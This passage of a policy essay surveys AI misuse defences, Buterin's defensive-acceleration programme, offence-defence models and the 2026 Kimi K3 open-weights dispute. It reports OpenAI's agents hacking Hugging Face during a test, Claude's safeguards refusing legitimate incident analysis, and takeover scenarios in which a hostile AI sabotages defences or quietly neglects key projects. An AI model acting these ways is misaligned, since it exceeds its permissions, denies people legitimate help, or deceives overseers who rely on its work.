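They divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In one of their examples, a developer builds a general-purpose model (development) and a cybercriminal gets access to it (diffusion). The criminal uses it to automate spear phishing, sending deceptive messages tailored to individual employees of an arms manufacturer (use). One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the company's systems (initial harm). The criminal then sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people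 die as a result (impact).

Interventions in the first two steps change the AI or who can use it. The developer might train the model to refuse harmful requests, release it in stages, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. Bernardi and colleagues don't reject such measures, but a criminal can avoid them by switching to an open-weight model without safeguards. These measures also affect legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for instance, would hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists.

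The other three steps leave the model unchanged. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the government could make punishment more likely. *Defence* reduces the chance that the attempt succeeds. The company could train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits the damage if the attempt succeeds. The company could plant misleading documents, and the government could discourage experts from working for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten knowledge to make sense of the files.

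A simplified formula, which is not in the paper, shows how partial measures combine:

*H = N × a × s × d*

The expected yearly harm, *H*, is the product of the number of people with the capability (*N*), the chance that any one of them attempts an attack (*a*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) and the damage from a success (*d*). Containment lowers *N*, avoidance lowers *a*, defence lowers *s* and remedy lowers *d*. Halving *a*, *s* and *d* cuts the harm to an eighth, but if *N* has meanwhile grown a hundredfold, the harm is still more than twelve times what it was. Adaptation therefore has to be very effective to compensate for wide diffusion, and remedy helps little when a single successful attack would be intolerable.

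### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also put the main defences outside the model. They argue that a model often lacks the information to recognize misuse. A phishing campaign involves searching social media, choosing targets and writing persuasive emails, and none of these tasks is harmful in itself. The model that writes the email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. If the developer makes the model refuse all such requests, it blocks honest users too, but letting it accept them helps criminals. Email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

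They also argue that capable AI helps defenders. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools that test open-source software for flaws. If developers trained every model to refuse such work, defenders would lose this help, but determined attackers could train their own models.

They use "resilience" to mean preparing for a shock, such as a leaked model, so that harm is less likely to follow and is limited if it does. Whatever AI turns out to be like, they recommend protecting the free press and other foundations of democracy, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems. Other measures, including open model releases and greater competition, would help with ordinary misuse but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to reverse course.

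They expect nonproliferation to make society more fragile. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through flaws shared by computers running Windows. Nonproliferation can also fail suddenly, through a leak or a cheaper training method, and a government that relied on it may have neglected its other defences. Only employees of the few permitted companies would have the deep access to models that some safety research requires.

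The claim that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against AI-enabled bioterrorism is less convincing. Controls on dangerous materials apply to both, but a control that stops most of a few attempts may not be good enough if AI allows many more people to try. The argument includes no estimate of how many people that might be.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change workplaces slowly because organizations take time to adopt it, but they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for that. They base their optimism about cybersecurity instead on the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. For years these tools have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders adopted them too, and could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. The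 transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time.

The essay also gives three tests for how "extraordinary" a government intervention is. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, especially when a less restrictive alternative exists, if it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

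On this scale, Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and chip export controls as modest. A permanent ban on capable open-weight models would meet at least the first two tests, and would also meet the third if imposed by executive order. They also describe a 1995 US bill, written after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

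The tests work well for sorting policies when societies can learn from small failures. They are harder to apply to a pandemic, where the first demonstrated harm could be the catastrophe itself. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution in some cases, but they don't say how much evidence would justify it.

Their views have also changed. AI as Normal Technology published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The article calls for AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. It also calls for investment in better ways to control agents, since existing methods would have prevented that incident but may not be enough for more capable systems. Societal resilience alone would not impose these duties on developers.

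### When a few months are not enough

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that nonproliferation can delay wide access by a few months at most. A delay that short supports their case for building resilience but leaves very little time to do it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful offensive AI to benign users.

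Repair is also slower than discovery. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that new frontier models found more flaws, and found them faster, in 2026, but that this did not speed up repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon explain that developers must test each fix carefully because a bad one can break working systems, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024. A surge in discovered flaws could therefore leave defenders worse off for a while, even if every flaw is fixable.

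One reply is that defenders don't have to protect everything at once. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest starting with cloud and security companies, whose improvements reach many customers, or with water, power and communications, where an attack would do the most damage. Another is that defenders can start work when a capability is forecast, instead of waiting for its release. Bernardi and colleagues describe how two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, anticipated AI that finds software flaws and invested in hardening infrastructure before the capability became common.

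These replies work best for software that its makers can update remotely. If a defence takes years to build and the warning comes only months before the capability spreads, no choice of priorities will have it ready in time. Proponents of containment have a good argument in such cases, provided they can hold the capability back for years.

### Time that nobody has to use

People may not use a delay to build defences. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years, but Chinese vaccines were less potent than Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

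Early access to a model is of limited use to the organizations furthest behind. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems, and they compete with banks for the same security experts. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that organizations may not adopt AI defences when regulation is unclear, for fear of breaking the rules. Companies also have little incentive to develop products for this small, fragmented market.

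Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organize the work in three stages. *Triage* means deciding whom to help first. *Translation* means turning a general model into a tool that a hospital or water utility can use safely. *Distribution* means placing engineers inside organizations that can't install the tool themselves. ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme is a small example of translation. It is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building digital replicas of hospitals to test the tools. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, which would give companies a reason to develop them.

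This answer works only if governments act. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow action in the United States on a political system with too many points at which someone can block a decision. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to repair normal policymaking, but their diagnosis weakens their case in the short run, because a government that can't use a six-month buffer well may not build resilience without one either.

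### Models that become more dangerous after release

People can make a released open-weight model more capable without retraining it from scratch. The inequality therefore errs in treating the date of spread as fixed once such a model appears. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements *non-model gains* and describes three kinds that already occur.

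*Inference gain* comes from spending more computation when the model answers a question. For example, a technique called recursive self-aggregation let a Qwen3 model with about four billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Systems gain* comes from what people build around the model, including tools, instructions and teams of cooperating agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. *Asset gain* comes from something the original developer didn't have, such as classified data or specialized equipment. Few actors hold such assets, but specialized data can sometimes improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would.

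These gains can end a buffer without warning. A model that seemed harmless when its developer published the weights may become dangerous when someone finds a better way to use it. Once people know how to build an effective system around a model, that knowledge spreads freely. Toner warned that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Skeptics reply that the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important, but they worry that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with cheap additions, even if the best systems stay ahead.

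Forecasters can allow for part of this. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what an attacker could get out of a model with a given budget and time, and that developers repeat their tests when new techniques appear. They expect gains from extra computation to be easier to predict than gains from better tools. This uncertainty about tools is a reason to count *t_spread* from the day an open-weight model could plausibly reach the capability with good tools, even if nobody has yet shown that it can. Doing so shortens the estimated buffer, so some defences that seemed to fit inside it no longer do.

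## Defensive accelerationism: building technology that favours defence

Toner would use the adaptation buffer to prepare for particular threats. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder in general, whoever has the strongest AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this programme *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up inventions that protect people, without giving governments or a few companies more control.

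### Four meanings of "d"

The name is a reply to *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology to advance faster because its benefits have been so large. Buterin agrees with much of this. He thinks US regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, and he points out that the gains in life expectancy over the past century are much larger than the losses from the world wars. But he doesn't think speed is enough. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and he doubts that companies seeking profit will choose the safest technologies on their own. He also thinks e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons depends on believing that the strongest military power will nearly always be on the right side. He makes an exception for AI, which he considers a new kind of mind that could overtake humans and might kill everyone.

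The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. The last comes from "differential technology development", an older proposal to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin wants to accelerate four kinds of defence:

| Kind | Examples he gives |
|---|---|
| Physical | Infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as satellite internet in Ukraine |
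| Biological | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that local facilities can make |
| Cyber | Secure chips in phones, browsers that isolate programs, proofs of identity that reveal no personal data |
| Informational | Prediction markets, scam warnings, and Community Notes, which adds notes to posts when users across the political spectrum approve them |

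He separates the last two by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone can see that a thief emptying a digital wallet is attacking its owner, but people often disagree about which side of a political argument is spreading falsehoods. He admits that some of his informational tools help people reach agreement more than they defend anyone.

Buterin's January 2025 essay, *d/acc*, explains why he wants defence, decentralization and acceleration together. Decentralized acceleration without defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by offering protection. Defence under central control fails if the central authority is the danger. Slowing technology down gives up its benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He considers nuclear nonproliferation a case where slowing down has worked so far, but he doesn't expect such strategies to work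 forever.

### Dispersed power as a safeguard

Buterin begins his case for dispersing power with geography. Switzerland leaves much of its government to the cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and he thinks it could survive that way partly because its mountains are hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe had no such protection and, in his view, produced the opposite kind of government. He infers that people who can defend themselves easily need a powerful ruler less. The examples are only suggestive, since North Korea is also mountainous and is a dictatorship.

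He also argues that a central authority can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. He notes that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. AI could make a bad government harder to escape, because software could watch everyone at once and robot soldiers wouldn't refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes have.

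In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin extends the argument to AI that turns against people. He is responding to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, a dominant AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that people with AI only slightly weaker than the leader's can use it to find software flaws, detect new pathogens and analyse attempts to manipulate them. He therefore thinks it important that AI spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and that US companies increase the danger when they race to beat China. He does not conclude that openness alone makes advancing the frontier good.

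However, the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of users, which is an argument for containment. Defences would have to cut each person's chance of causing a catastrophe about a hundredfold to bring the 63% yearly risk from a million users down to 1% without taking the model from anyone. Wide access can protect people from a tyrant or a dominant AI, but it also increases the risk from terrorists until strong defences exist.

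Buterin doubts that power would stay dispersed on its own. Ethereum's developers try to keep any one version of its software from running more than half of the network. Prysm, the leading version, fell from over 70% of the network to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Many markets become monopolies, and an AI that can improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. In the long run, he hopes people will merge with AI, beginning with devices that connect brains to computers, so that humans keep some say in what happens.

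Buterin is nevertheless more afraid of a deliberate monopoly. In nine small online polls he ran in 2023, most respondents said they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years than let a single company, government or international body control it. The respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but the results suggest that some opponents of licensing would accept a delay that applied to everyone.

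### Liability first, then a limit on computing

Buterin's January 2025 essay responds to an objection from AI safety researchers that he found compelling. They argue that if superintelligence may be only about five years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin offers two ways to slow it.

He would begin with legal liability for harm that an AI causes. He prefers to hold users responsible, because they decide what to do with a model. Users who could be sued would also want tools that follow their instructions, which would give developers a reason not to build agents that act on their own. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would consider making developers and the companies that run the models liable as well. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks during an attack, to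 encourage them to secure it.

Liability adapts to new technology better than a rule based on training costs. A failed California bill, SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek soon produced a leading model with a training run that cost about $6 million. Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models, because an anonymous user can run one without going through a company. Buterin thinks this is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed, but an attacker may not need the most powerful models.

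If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Governments would use it at a critical moment, for example if a nearly superintelligent AI began doing things that risked catastrophic damage. Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that stopped them working unless three international bodies, at least one without military ties, all signed a weekly authorization. Each authorization would cover every such chip in the world, so nobody could exempt an army or shut down a single rival. Consumer computers would be unaffected.

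Under this design, each of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is an odd result for a programme meant to disperse power. The all-or-nothing rule makes that power harder to use against one country, but it doesn't prevent blackmail. The limit would also weaken with time. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would offset a tenfold cut in computing in about two years. Buterin calls both liability and the limit stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

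In 2026 Buterin supported a milder slowdown. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) describes a post of 8 November in which he defended opponents of new data centres. He argued that better algorithms would let existing data centres do within four years what larger ones could do in two, and that the world needed the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also argued that a one-year delay to AI would delay science by much less, because research depends on many other things. Five days earlier, *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) had reported that he thought trying to put a brake on AI was hopeless. The two statements are compatible if he thinks a slower build-out is possible and a general halt is not, but it is unclear how much delay he expects.

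Buterin is more consistent in opposing unequal access. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he supported the Chinese company Moonshot when it left advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He considers limits on what a model can do much less harmful than limits on who can use it, which could make people second- or third-class citizens according to their nationality and credentials. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he criticized "Plan C", under which safety-minded companies would build a lead over less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt. He fears these companies would come to distrust one another, and he wants wider access to open-weight models instead.

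### What the offence-defence balance measures

D/acc depends on the *offence-defence balance*, or how easily attackers can do harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome a $1 million defence, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage.

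A favourable ratio does not guarantee safety, because an attacker with $4 million would still win. Nor is there one ratio for all of cyber or all of biology. Stealing a company's files and shutting down a power grid are different contests, with different costs on each side. The ratio can also change as both sides spend more, which is the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

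One of their examples is the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender makes enough to find *D*. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number of zero-days is:

*S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. Here is the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort:

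| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few remain for the attacker to use. A defender who finds them all is safe even from a much richer attacker.

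AI tools that make flaws easier to find have the same effect as more effort by both attackers and defenders. If these tools spread widely, they could make software less secure for a while and more secure later. The model can't show how long software would stay less secure. It also assumes that no new flaws appear and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, although many organizations are slow to install fixes. On the other hand, attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which would help the defenders.

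More effort eventually favours defence in this model because the defender can cover every opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do the same against incoming missiles. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. If both sides build ten times as much, so that the ship faces a hundred missiles instead of ten, the number that get through rises from 2.5 to 25. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later work.

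Partial progress towards defence could make things worse, even where defence can eventually win. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because they must then arm heavily to deter attacks, and any wars are large. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less damaging. Moving from a large offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both states worse off. The model covers only states, so it is of little use for assessing threats from terrorists.

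### Attacks without an affordable defence

Some threats may have no defence that people can afford or would accept. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, so that society needn't watch everyone for signs of violence. Discussing Buterin's reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) says he too would prefer armour where it is possible, but that police catch murderers because nobody can give the whole population body armour. He would decide case by case. Buterin concedes much of this in his 2023 essay, saying that defensive technology doesn't work in every domain and using the same example of body armour.

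In biology, he proposes combining several imperfect defences. He guesses that better air quality could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it 18-fold, which he says would be enough to stop even measles. That figure holds only if almost everyone uses the defences. If each one covered only half of infections, independently of the others, the combined reduction would be about threefold. Installing enough filters and sensors could also take years.

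Buterin admits that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. He argues that a defence doesn't have to be perfect, since a powerful AI might not attack if it expected to fail even partly. The prospect of partial failure might deter an attacker with something to lose, but probably not a cult that expects the world to end.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also argued that strong defences in one field can compensate for weak ones in another. Cannons, for instance, made castles obsolete but didn't clearly make warfare as a whole more favourable to attackers. The argument is plausible for armies, which can change tactics, but secure computers can't stop a virus from spreading between people.

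### If the leader always builds faster

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the strongest AI could outbuild everyone else's. In his scenario, the leading AI is already hostile, but its company and the US government trust it. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, because the leader could sabotage the friendly AI's defences or invent attacks it had not anticipated. He would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

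Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, replied that six months matters less if an AI needs years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover. He also thought it would help to have several independent companies, since only one of them would need to make a trustworthy AI. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, cautioned that if every superintelligence were hostile, several of them could cooperate against people.

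They also disagreed about whether people would notice if a hostile AI did poor work on defence. Davidson suggested that human experts could list the 50 best defensive projects and be suspicious if the AI left any out. Kokotajlo thought the AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that experts would argue about whether the omissions proved anything. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that the defences needed depend on how an AI tries to take over. One that gradually gathers power and resources might never release a pathogen, in which case air filters would not help.

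Despite these objections, Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open-weight models becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous, even if it is well-behaved. He wants countries to jointly govern the development of advanced AI, which he thinks could work even if attackers usually have the advantage.

### Defensive tools that attackers can use

Developers and thieves can both use a program that finds software flaws, and it helps whoever runs it first. A surveillance network can be used to detect pathogens or to track dissidents, and Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a centrally run defence and turn it into a weapon. He acknowledges that some technologies are not clearly defensive or offensive, and recommends tools that are naturally better at protecting than destroying, such as air filters. In software, he most favours *formal verification*,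 a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Such a proof mainly helps the program's users.

CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September 2026 Buterin called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided developers change how they work. He argued that because AI can now prove difficult theorems, it should be able to prove that entire programs are secure. But a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin apuesta el 90% de su fortuna* (2026) reports that he also cautioned that verified systems can fail if developers start from wrong assumptions. One assumption is that the underlying cryptography is secure. A month later, he warned that AI might weaken that cryptography, according to Ishtiaque's *AI Could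 Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (2026).

### Projects and money

In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the more practical objection that people rarely build defences in advance. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built a defensive AI to help people with AI-induced psychosis.

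Some people are trying to build defences early. In 2021 a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu funded two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Balvi funds work on ultraviolet disinfection, air quality, vaccines, cheap tests and early detection of epidemics, and requires the results to be open source. iProUP reports that Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biological defence and cybersecurity. Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, has run a programme called def/acc.

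In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that indoor air matters, but he gave no figures for infections or cyberattacks prevented. He also acknowledged that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary, which makes it harder for outsiders to check or build on them. They are proprietary partly because projects designed to avoid central control have trouble charging users.

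One of his proposed remedies is *deep funding*, a way to divide donations among open projects. Jurors compare two projects at a time and estimate which contributed more to some result, since people are bad at judging a project's total value to humanity. Competing AI models then estimate the results of comparisons that no juror has made, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers determines how the money is divided.

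## Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter of July 2026

Buterin's argument for wide access assumes that most people can get AI only slightly weaker than the leader's. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI came close enough to offering such AI that it alarmed officials in Washington. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its apps and API on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), it was the largest open-weight model so far.

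### How close K3 came

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI conceded that its model trailed two closed American models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 did lead on SWE Marathon, a programming benchmark, with a score of 42 against 39 for Sol and 35 for Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scored 43.5 against Fable 5's 53.3. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and the models did not all use the same supporting software, so small differences mean little.

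Anyone can download K3, but few have the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips, and the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. A criminal could not run K3 on a laptop but could rent enough hardware to run it.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The best US models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

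The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so this result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

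K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models would refuse some of a criminal's requests, so the raw scores overstate how much more a closed model would help him than K3 would.

UK AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute's warning that defenders had only a short time before today's frontier cyber abilities might become available without the same safeguards. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

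### From talk of a ban to the letter

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by Axios, says the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2025. This would have kept Americans from using their technology without a licence. Officials also considered measures short of a ban, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings that might deter companies, as well as sanctions over distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cyber.

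A ban would have been hard to define. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks whether it would cover an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Once the weights were public, a US rule could restrict American users but could not make Moonshot take the model back.

Start-ups objected first. On 22 July Y Combinator, which funds and trains new companies, published a letter with 178 founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders who answered Y Combinator's survey used open-weight models in their products, though the survey covered only its own network.

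Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and the list eventually grew to about 270 names, but Anthropic never signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

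Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

### The letter's claims and Amodei's answers

The signatories argue that the United States will succeed more by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms than by owning the best model. With open weights, an organization can use a cheap, specialized model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. Amodei agrees that open weights expand access, but he is more concerned with who leads at the frontier. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. That danger would be the same whether or not American companies used the model or anyone could download it.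 In Toner's terms, he has a frontier target, so he cares more about chips than about published weights.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition among model developers and also among cloud, chip and software companies. Amodei agrees "at least for some use cases". *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites an estimate by Mozilla, Krikorian's employer, that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. Either open models are much cheaper for the same work, or people mostly use them for less valuable tasks, and users benefit in both cases.

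The signatories use "sovereignty" mainly to mean that a customer can keep its data, adapt a model and run it anywhere without depending on one supplier. Amodei accepts that customers gain control. Mozilla signed the letter, but Krikorian thinks customers need more than open weights. They also need control of the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do, and he says the closed companies are keeping that control for themselves. The signatories also promise American sovereignty, which is harder to reconcile with the models people use, because most of the capable open-weight ones are Chinese, as Hedlin notes. An American company with K3 on its own servers can keep using it without Moonshot's permission, but it needs Moonshot or another developer for a better version.

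The two sides disagree about security. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that wide access lets more teams find and fix flaws. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators first turned to Anthropic's Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated analysing an attack like launching one. The investigators then switched to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened.

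Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he worries most about biology, where he expects defence to take years. In cybersecurity, open models have helped both sides. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face with an investigation, and its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's tests. The Hugging Face case also shows a fault in Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could correct it by giving verified investigators a version that refuses less, without publishing any weights.

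The signatories' last claim is that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a closed one can fail in ways nobody outside can detect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Amodei denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The signatories have a good case on research, because scientists can run experiments on downloaded weights that would require the developer's permission on a closed model. But a better safeguard discovered after release protects only the people who choose to install it, and an attacker can keep using the old copy.

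### What both sides accept

Neither Amodei nor the signatories want to ban open weights as a category. Both would use targeted legal and commercial measures against companies that unlawfully extract a closed model's abilities. Amodei adds that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would protect his own industry from competition but not reduce misuse, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

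He also asks the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

The signatories also favour evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm is sensible when a company can withdraw or repair its product. It is riskier with open weights because, as the signatories acknowledge, modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

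Neither side explains what should happen if a model fails mandatory testing. A closed developer could add filters or limit who uses the dangerous functions. An open-weight developer would have to remove the danger from the model itself or keep the weights private, so testing could still block a release. Amodei hopes that new training methods, including work by Anthropic and AE Studio, will make that less common. He also accepts that testing would have to be global, which means persuading China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it is threatened by them too.

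### How much a release adds

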